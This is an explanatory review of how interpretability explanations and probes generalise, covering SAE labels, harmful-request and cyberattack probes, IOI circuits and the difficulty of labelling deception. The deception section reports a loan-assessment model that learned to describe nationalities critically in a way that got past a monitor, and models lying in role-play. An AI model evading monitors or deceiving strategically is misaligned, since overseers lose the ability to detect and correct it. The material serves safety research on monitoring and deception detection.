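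A label can also be accurate on every corpus and still be too vague to be useful. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed labels that people had written for features. Of 106 labels that occurred more than once, 60 referred to features in at least two layers. Several features shared the label "plural nouns", although the annotators had noted that some were active in algebra and others in scientific writing. Examples from several kinds of text would help annotators include that context in the label.

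Even an average over features depends on an input distribution. Suppose 99 features have an explanation score of 0.9 and are each active on 1 token in 10,000, while one feature has a score of 0.1 and is active on 1 token in 10. The plain average is 0.89. Weighting by how often each feature is active lowers it to 0.17, because the one badly explained feature accounts for most of the activity. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

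### Sparse autoencoders and their training text

Most of these features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active features at a time. Its designers choose the text it learns from, and that choice affects which features there are to explain.

In 2024, researchers tested this on refusals in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained two sparse autoencoders of the same size on the same layer, one with text from the Pile and the other with conversations between people and chatbots. On general measures, each had a moderate advantage on its own kind of text:

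| Training text | Variation explained in chat | Variation explained in the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The difference was much larger for refusal itself. The researchers subtracted the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones to get a direction known to control refusal. Then they tried to rebuild that direction from each autoencoder's features. It took more than 32 features from the Pile autoencoder to rebuild it better than a single feature from the chat autoencoder did.

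The best feature from the autoencoder trained on chat text was active at the end of harmful requests. The closest feature from the autoencoder trained on the Pile seemed to respond to any mention of harm, including words such as "bomb". The researchers explain that web text often mentions harm but rarely contains harmful instructions, so an autoencoder with about 32,000 features is unlikely to learn one for such instructions. The training text mattered more than the model. An autoencoder trained with chat text on the base model, before its chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained with the Pile on the chat model.

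This result comes from one small model with one autoencoder per corpus, and autoencoders also differ by chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two large autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when only their random starting weights differed. The gap for refusal is probably too large to be due to chance, but training several autoencoders per corpus would have confirmed this or ruled it out.

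Work on a larger model suggests the same. Google DeepMind first trained its autoencoders for the chat version of Gemma 2 on web text formatted as user prompts, with no replies written by the model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained them further on real chat data that included such replies. Features from the new versions detected harmful requests better, but closed only about half the gap to an ordinary probe.

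Better text won't solve every problem with these features. A feature may be missing because the concept is absent from the training text or because the method failed to find it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

### What a probe learns besides its target

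A probe starts from labelled examples instead of unlabelled text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

score = w · x + b,

where x is the model's activation vector, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until examples with the property score higher than examples without it. Any difference between the two groups can help, including differences that have nothing to do with the property.

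Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues divide what a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and the true signal. Noise is a pattern in the training examples that doesn't appear in new examples of the same kind, and more data removes it. The true signal predicts the property everywhere, while spurious correlations predict it throughout the dataset but not outside it. More examples from the same sources don't remove these correlations, and a test set drawn at random from those sources won't reveal them.

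They found such a correlation in their own data. To train a probe for harmful requests, they took harmful examples from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. One of the features that best separated the groups seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that only the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. The datasets also differed in formatting, such as how often a prompt ended in a bracket.

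After correcting the formatting, they trained probes on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on requests from other datasets. The new requests also included two jailbreaks not in the training data, and harmless tasks that quoted harmful text, such as asking for synonyms of its key words. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the new requests.

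Probes built from a few sparse autoencoder features transferred worse. The researchers had expected the opposite, since each feature should represent one concept and leave less room for accidental patterns. A probe with about 20 features was nearly perfect on data like its training set but clearly worse on the new requests.

In a related experiment, linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations trailed the ordinary probe by 0.0018 on familiar data and by 0.048 on the new, out-of-distribution requests. The second gap is about 27 times as large, and the usual test on familiar data would have missed almost all of it.

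The comparison slightly favours the linear probe, because the researchers had used sparse autoencoder features to find and remove the question-mark problem. But Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, which tested whether Gemma 2's activations show that a question is answerable. Probes on the residual stream beat single features on data from the same domain, and the features transferred inconsistently to other domains.

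Probes trained on synthetic data can transfer well to real data. The abstract that the ICML website lists for the workshop talk *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* describes probes that detect conversations in which mistakes could cause serious harm. Trained only on synthetic conversations, the probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on varied real ones. Synthetic training data is therefore acceptable if the probe performs well on data from other sources.

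### When the prompts get longer

A probe can also fail because new inputs differ in form from its training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained mostly on short prompts because training on very long ones takes a lot of compute. They then tested the probes on attack requests hidden among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code.

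| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention, best window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first probe fails because a long prompt dilutes the request. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in an attack request scores 3 and every other token scores −1. With 50 other tokens, the average is (300 − 50) ÷ 150 = 1.7. With 900,000 other tokens, it is almost exactly −1. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but the harmless tokens still outweighed the request.

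Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution but makes false positives more likely on long prompts. If 1 harmless token in 100,000 scores 3 by accident, a 150-token prompt will hardly ever contain one, but a 900,000-token prompt will contain about nine. Using the ten-token window with the highest average works better because one stray token can't raise that average much.

Kramár and colleagues used only short prompts to set each probe's threshold, the score above which it flags a prompt. Some of the failures on long prompts may therefore come from a badly placed threshold rather than from the direction the probe learned. This difference doesn't matter to someone who wants to use the probe, because the threshold also has to work on long prompts.

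Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but raised the cost of training 22-fold. The window probe did almost as well without training on any long prompts. Researchers can therefore deal with a known shift by including it in the training data or by designing a probe that it won't affect, though neither is guaranteed to work. The training data included attacks spread over several turns of conversation, yet the window probe still missed 26% of those in the test set. It also missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, though only 2.4% of those disguised with older jailbreaks.

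The harmless examples matter just as much. The window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as a request to explain how a past breach happened. A probe trained without such questions could learn to detect the topic of security instead of the intention to attack. If the researchers had left these questions out of the test data, they would have reported a false alarm rate about a tenth as high.

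### Why realistic examples of deception are hard to obtain

Experts can label a request as harmful or harmless by reading the prompt. Deception is harder to label, because whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome.

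The first difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Other cases are less clear. In one experiment, a model that assessed loan applications learned to describe people of certain nationalities more critically, which got past a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have learned a habit that earned rewards.

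Chat models usually try to be honest, so researchers who need examples of lying often put them in a story that calls for it. One prompt in MASK, a test of honesty, casts the model as a guard who has to tell the President whether secret documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied in character, but it also described the guard's posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. When asked to guess who would write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. A probe trained on these answers to detect lying might detect fiction instead.

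A prompt can change what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. A researcher who knows the truth might label "I am Qwen" as a lie, but it could be an honest mistake. Telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK stories, so the two kinds of prompt seem to affect the model differently even though both produce false statements.

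Examples also don't carry over reliably from one model to another. An early version of one dataset contained a question about viruses, a statement that the right answer would help to build a weapon, and an instruction to reply with one letter. A wrong letter was meant to count as a lie. But Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that the error was deliberate, so these answers were not good examples of deception.

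The same caution applies to answers that the model under study didn't write. If the honest answers in a training set come from the model and the lies come from a script, a probe can separate them by recognising text that the model wouldn't have produced. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda note that a falsehood detector might respond when researchers force a model to output a statement it doesn't believe, even though the model hasn't chosen to mislead anyone.

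They consider five ways around the shortage:

| Approach | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes to be false | Much easier to produce | Researchers still have to know what it believes, and how to count fiction |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A stated intention to deceive is clear | Misses deception that the model doesn't write down |
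| Train a model to hold a belief and lie about it | More control over the belief | The training may change its answers and not its beliefs |
| Study agents carrying out real tasks | Actions can contradict statements | More possible explanations for each action |
| Train on simple lies and hope for transfer | Has worked elsewhere in machine learning | Checking it requires realistic examples |

The second approach could produce a lie detector that catches only models that write down their intention to lie, a problem Google DeepMind's interpretability team warned about.

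Smith, Chughtai and Nanda accept that a probe trained on simple lies might still detect strategic ones, but they argue that nobody can currently check. A high score on role-played lies is therefore evidence only about role-played lies. For now, the most useful step is to vary the scenario behind each example. If the model tells the same lie to someone who obviously already knows the truth, it is probably following a habit or an instruction rather than trying to deceive.

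### Choosing and splitting the data

For explaining a feature, a researcher can take these steps:

1. Collect passages from at least two corpora, including one like the text the explanation is meant to cover.
2. Show the explainer strong, weak and inactive examples, and record which corpus each came from.
3. Test the explanation on new passages from the same corpora and from one that played no part in writing it.
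4. Repeat the test with a second random sample before ranking features by their scores.
5. If the feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, report what text the autoencoder was trained on.

A probe needs more care with the split between training and test data:

1. Take positive and negative examples from the same sources where possible, and add negatives that resemble the positives in subject and wording.
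2. Compare the two groups on length, punctuation, format and authorship. Try to predict the labels from these alone, and correct the data if that works.
3. Keep whole datasets or kinds of attack out of training. Splitting one dataset at random leaves the same spurious correlations on both sides.
4. Choose the threshold on a separate validation set and leave it alone. Kramár and colleagues used different kinds of prompt for validation and testing, so that they couldn't tune the threshold to the test.
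5. Report misses and false alarms separately for each kind of test data.

An invented version of the question-mark problem shows why the second and third steps matter. A researcher has 2,000 requests from two datasets:

| | Instructions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 0 |
| Harmless | 400 | 600 |

Suppose the probe learns to add 2 to the score for signs of harm and subtract 3 for a question mark, and flags anything above 1. In the training data, harmful instructions score 2, harmless instructions score 0 and harmless questions score −3, so the probe gets every example right, as it will on a test set drawn at random from the same data. But harmful questions score 2 − 3 = −1, so the probe misses all of them.

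The researcher could have found the problem by predicting the labels from question marks alone, which is correct for 1,600 of the 2,000 requests (80%). The researcher can fix it by rewriting 500 of the harmful instructions as questions and 100 of the harmless questions as instructions, which leaves 500 requests in each of the four groups. Question marks then predict the label only half the time. The old probe would miss the 500 harmful questions and score 75%, so training on the balanced data would push the penalty for question marks towards zero.

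## Testing an explanation on inputs it was not built from

Balancing a dataset removes only the shortcuts that a researcher has thought of. A stricter test uses the explanation itself to work out where it should fail:

1. State the explanation precisely enough to predict the model's answer on a new input.
2. Find an input on which it predicts a wrong answer, an odd one or none at all.
3. Write many variants of that input, and matching inputs without the change.
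4. Run both the full model and the explanation on all of them. For a circuit, this means running the model with everything outside the circuit ablated.
5. Compare the two prompt by prompt as well as on average.
6. State the range of inputs over which the explanation held.

### Repeating the other name

One such test for indirect object identification (IOI) adds a sentence that repeats the recipient's name. Both names then occur twice, and the circuit's procedure gives no answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' prompts, David and Elizabeth are working at a school, David has a good day, and the model has to complete a sentence in which Elizabeth gives someone a bone. GPT-2 small preferred the giver's name on 23.4% of such prompts, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence.

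The circuit therefore helped the researchers predict a weakness, and one of them needed only about an hour to think of these prompts. The researchers admit that they could have found the same prompts by trial and error, without the circuit. A good control would add a sentence that repeats the giver's name instead of the recipient's, which doesn't change the procedure's answer. If errors rose just as much, the cause would be the extra sentence and not the repeated recipient.

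The model also did better than the procedure predicts, since it should have been wrong about half the time if it had no way to choose between two repeated names. Researchers have to run the circuit on the same prompts to find out whether the circuit accounts for the additional correct answers.

### A circuit that does better than the model

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with 200 prompts of each of three kinds:

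- Original: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Mary twice: the same prompt with "Mary was happy" added before John gives the drink
- Mary three times: the same prompt with both "Mary was happy" and "Mary sat on a bench" added there

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit minus model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | −0.365 | 0.895 |
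| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 0.604 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 1.947 | 2.586 |

A faithfulness score above 1 means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the model does. This is a mismatch, because the circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour, including where the model does poorly. The model's preference fell by about two-thirds between the first row and the last, while the circuit's hardly changed. Anyone who used the circuit to predict how GPT-2 small handles these prompts would have missed the decline.

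Wu and colleagues warn that faithfulness scores can be extreme just because the model's own response is small. Here the gap in logits also grew, so a small response isn't the main problem.

The circuit did so well because of the way researchers test it. It includes the heads that detect repeated names, but mostly at the second "John", which is where the repetition occurs in the original prompts. With "Mary" repeated too, the test goes as follows:

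1. In the full model, some of these heads respond to both repeated names. One S-inhibition head, which turns the name movers away from a name, attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary".
2. In the circuit test, mean ablation erases the signal from the second "Mary", because the paths from that word to these heads aren't in the circuit. The same S-inhibition head now attends more than twice as strongly to "John".
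3. The name movers turn away from "John" and output "Mary".

The ablation had removed the evidence for the wrong answer. By choosing which positions to include, the researchers had in effect determined which repeated name the circuit would drop. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after S2, their label for the second mention of the subject. It doesn't show up on the original prompts, where only one name repeats.

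### Whether the IOI circuit generalised

Nainani and colleagues then used path patching to look for the circuits that GPT-2 small uses on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with only extra connections added to carry information from the later mentions of "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition.

| Prompts | Connections in new circuit | Overlap with original circuit | New circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
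|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary twice | 120 | 92% | 1.621 | 0.77 |
| Mary three times | 130 | 85% | 0.974 | 0.79 |

Both new circuits contain all 110 of the original circuit's connections. They have 120 and 130 connections in total, so the overlaps are about 92% and 85%. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The added connections support this because they process the second "Mary" the way the original circuit processes the second "John".

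The overlap figures overstate the result. Part of the analysis started from the original circuit and added connections to it, which guarantees a high overlap. The path patching is better evidence because it covered all the heads and found no important new ones. The new circuits also aren't very faithful. When "Mary" occurs twice, the error in the logit difference falls only from 0.604 to 0.497, though it falls from 1.947 to 0.253 when the name occurs three times.

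It is also unclear how the model chooses between the two repeated names. Two of the S-inhibition heads attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model usually predicts "Mary". This does not explain how those heads identify "John" as the name to avoid. Nainani and colleagues suspect that an early head contributes by attending mainly to whichever name comes first. Both the model and the new circuit perform better when the recipient comes first, but they left a detailed study of this choice for later work.

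For these three kinds of prompt, the range of the explanation depends on which part of it we mean:

- The list of heads holds for all three.
- The published circuit matches the model's average preference fairly well only on the original prompts.
- The three-step procedure also covers only the original prompts, since it has no rule for choosing between two repeated names.

We should accept that GPT-2 small reuses the heads, but reject the claim that the original circuit explains its behaviour on the new prompts.

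### How an average can hide the failures

Even on a wider set of inputs, an average can hide the prompts on which an explanation fails. Suppose a researcher predicts that a change to the model will raise the logit difference, and it adds 1 on 90% of prompts and subtracts 4 on the other 10%. The average effect is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = +0.5,

so the prediction seems right. But if the second kind of prompt made up 25% of the set, the average would be 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and the same change would seem to do harm. The sign depends on whether the first kind makes up more than 80% of the prompts, which may only reflect how the researcher wrote the templates.

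*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes two real cases. In one, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for IOI as a whole, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the giver's name came first. In the other, researchers steered a model's answers to questions about gun rights by adding a vector to its activations. The average moved smoothly in the intended direction, but a significant fraction of individual answers moved the other way.

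The note's author recommends reporting the variance along with the average. In the invented example, the standard deviation is 1.5, three times the average effect, so a reader would know that something was wrong. To find out which prompts were responsible, the researcher would still have to look at them individually. The author warns against removing examples until the variance is small, because that begins to look like p-hacking.

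### Looking for the worst inputs

Another way to find hidden failures is to search for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from the model, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They tested published circuits for three tasks:

- IOI in GPT-2 small
- Greater-than in GPT-2 small, where the model completes a sentence such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year
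- Docstring in a four-layer model without MLPs, where the model names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function

For each task, one study paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 contrast inputs, making a million pairs. It set everything outside the circuit to its value on the contrast input, then measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's. Because the replacement values can affect the score, the study also included a version in which the contrast input matched the prompt more closely. For IOI, this version kept the place and object and changed only the names.

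| Task | Contrast | Average | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

The matched rows are fairer to the circuits because researchers had found the circuits using matched contrasts. Even in those rows, the worst IOI result is 15 times the average. In one of the worst prompts, an ordinary IOI example, Alicia and Steven had fun at the hospital, and the last sentence began "Steven gave a kiss to". The model's top prediction was "Alicia", but the circuit's was "Steven".

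Seven of the ten worst-matched cases involved a kiss or a necklace. We would expect two or three by chance, because the prompts used eight objects equally often. The researchers suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The contrast input may also be a cause. In four of the ten cases, it happened to contain one of the two names in the prompt, so the ablated components could have carried information about that name into the test.

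The greater-than circuit did much better. Its worst cases paired a late year such as 1694 with a contrast year ending in 01, where the ranges of acceptable answers differ most. In all ten of the worst cases with any contrast, the circuit's top answer still matched the model's. A search for bad inputs can therefore strengthen the case for a circuit if it finds only mild, predictable failures.

For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst cases with any contrast used the same contrast input. That input contained a parameter called "file", which the circuit often predicted even though it wasn't in the prompt.

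Researchers don't need a million pairs for a rough limit on how bad the failures are. If n pairs are drawn independently, the chance that the largest error is at least as big as the true 95th percentile is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

In a random sample of 59 pairs, the largest error has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile. It may be far above that percentile, so a tighter estimate requires more pairs. According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 1,282 pairs are enough for 95% confidence that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th.

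These limits apply only to the distribution the pairs came from. Adding more prompts about the same eight objects would not show what the circuit does with a ninth.

### Proving that a circuit holds

Recent work tries to replace some of this sampling with proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines an input-robust circuit as one that stays close to the model throughout a continuous region:

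size of (circuit's output on z − model's output on z) ≤ δ, for every input z within a distance ε of a chosen example.

The values outside the circuit are fixed, and δ is the largest error the researcher will accept. The guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, but only near the chosen examples. In a language model, a small change to the vectors that represent a sentence usually doesn't produce another sentence, so the guarantee might not extend to a new object or template.

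*Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the circuit search on versions of the dataset with random examples deleted and records how often each component is included. It then certifies some components as inside or outside the circuit and leaves the rest undecided. The certified choices can't change if someone adds, removes or replaces a limited number of examples in the dataset.

The paper treats this stability as a prerequisite for a circuit to work out of distribution. Stability alone isn't enough, since the animacy circuit that Punzo and colleagues found in GPT-2 small was stable across samples but failed on another dataset.

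### Simplified models that fail elsewhere

Explanations other than circuits also need this kind of test. Researchers often simplify a component before interpreting it, for example by reducing its activations to a few dimensions that they can plot. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) put the simplified component back into the model and checked whether the model still behaved the same way.

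The models were two-layer transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, such as "([])[]". Each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket, so the task is algorithmic. The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The models learned to predict closing brackets perfectly on new strings with familiar patterns and almost perfectly on strings with unfamiliar patterns. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, their accuracy was about 75%.

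The second attention layer finds the matching bracket by comparing a vector for the current position with one for each earlier position. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors by keeping only the directions in which they varied most across 1,000 training strings. With four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns but often gave different answers on unfamiliar ones.

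The lost dimensions seem to contain details about nesting depth. One of the strongest patterns in the vectors was whether the depth was odd or even, which can distinguish depth 12 from depth 11 but not from depth 10. Both the original and simplified models tended to be off by two levels on shallower brackets, but an eight-dimensional version also failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

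A different simplification made the model look better than it was. Friedman and colleagues forced the layer to put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket, whereas the original sometimes spread it over several. The simplified model matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Like the IOI circuit on prompts with two repeated names, it did not reproduce one of the original model's weaknesses.

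They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character in Java code. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and Java keywords. When they simplified one head that seemed to be an induction head, 75% of the correct predictions of repeated names stayed the same on Java, but as few as 61% did on the other languages.

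The mechanism behind an algorithmic task may be easier to describe, but a small omission can do more damage because other cues don't make up for it. To predict a repeated name, for example, the model must find one earlier word exactly, while several nearby cues can help it predict a space or keyword. The pattern wasn't universal, since Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap. The models were also small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

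Using more varied data to choose the dimensions might help. A method that keeps the dimensions with the most variation could still drop a feature that matters for unusual inputs, because such a feature can account for little of the variation in the activations.

### The IOI circuit on another task

The most encouraging result is that much of the IOI circuit works on a different task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) first reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. They then studied the Colored Objects task. After one solved example, the model might be given a list containing a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and have to name the colour of the pencil.

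Both tasks require the model to copy one of several words from the prompt. Merullo and colleagues selected the most important 2% of heads for each task. Of the 32 heads selected in total, 25 (78%) were in both circuits. Heads that detect repetition and heads that copy the answer did much the same jobs in both. The main difference was that three heads in the colour task gathered information about the object in question and directed the copying heads towards its colour, whereas inhibition heads in IOI direct them away from the wrong name.

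The model always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all the colours and so didn't help to rule out the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads, and a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours:

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
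| The head that lowers scores | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than the changes in the rest of the model, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. The copying heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the IOI circuit. This happened even on prompts that the model had already answered correctly.

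The success supports describing these heads generally as a way to choose between words in the prompt, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses them for every task. Merullo and colleagues note that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small seems to have almost nothing in common with the IOI circuit. Even on IOI, one head behaved differently in the larger model. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name, but the corresponding head in GPT-2 Medium attends to the giver and lowers the score of the wrong name.

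### Tests on larger models

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as well as GPT-2 small. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, then found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. One task was entity binding, in which the prompt lists the object in each of several boxes and the model has to name what one box contains.

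| Task | Pairs tested | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 32% of the pairs transferred in both directions. This figure mostly reflects entity binding, which supplied three-quarters of the pairs. Transfer rates differed greatly between tasks, and every pair transferred for repeated sequences.

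Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found on prompts that asked about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts, but only 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth. Others may have been small, because Rai and colleagues counted as a failure any loss of faithfulness larger than their estimate of sampling noise.

When transfer works in only one direction, the circuit for one variant may contain everything the other variant requires plus something extra, or two different mechanisms may partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, and four of them came from IOI. But Makou and colleagues found that circuits for words of one frequency mostly worked for words of another, so the effect of changing the inputs depends on which property of them changes.

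A circuit that works on a wider set of inputs can also contain more than one mechanism. To show this, Rai and colleagues combined addition and entity binding in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

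The mixed circuit passed both tests, but it was largely a combination of the two separate circuits, with 98% of its connections coming from at least one of them. A researcher who saw only the last row could easily have concluded that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

Rai and colleagues suggest scoring the importance of every connection on each prompt separately, grouping prompts with similar scores, and finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses, which researchers still have to test by running each circuit on the other groups.

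### Different explanations with the same outputs

Even perfect agreement on every input may not identify how a model works. Consider XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise outputs 0. These three formulas all give the right answers when a and b are 0 or 1:

- |a − b|
- a + b − 2ab
- the larger of a and b, minus the smaller

Testing the inputs 0 and 10 doesn't distinguish the three formulas, because they all give 10. Testing 10 and 10 rules out the second formula, which gives −180 while the others give 0. The first and third formulas agree for every pair of numbers, so testing more inputs can't show which of them a network uses.

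In 2026, researchers looked for this problem in real networks trained to compute XOR, with so few neurons that they could check every possible circuit. In one network, several different circuits gave the right answer on all four ordinary inputs. The researchers added noise to the inputs and then tried much larger values, but they still could not tell the two best circuits apart. In another network, trained with almost no noise, one circuit did better on noisy inputs and a different one did better on large inputs.

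The same difficulty occurs in language models. In the *CircuitKIT* experiments, one IOI circuit scored well on faithfulness although its top-ranked components included none of the published heads that Seth and colleagues checked.

The researchers compared the two best circuits for the XOR network by changing neurons that each circuit shared with the full network and checking whether the outputs of both changed in the same way. One circuit followed the network slightly more closely. When they instead gave extreme values to neurons outside the circuits, the full network's behaviour changed in ways that neither circuit predicted. The researchers preferred the circuit that had followed the network more closely, but didn't think the difference was large enough to decide between the two, even though the network was small enough to test every alternative.
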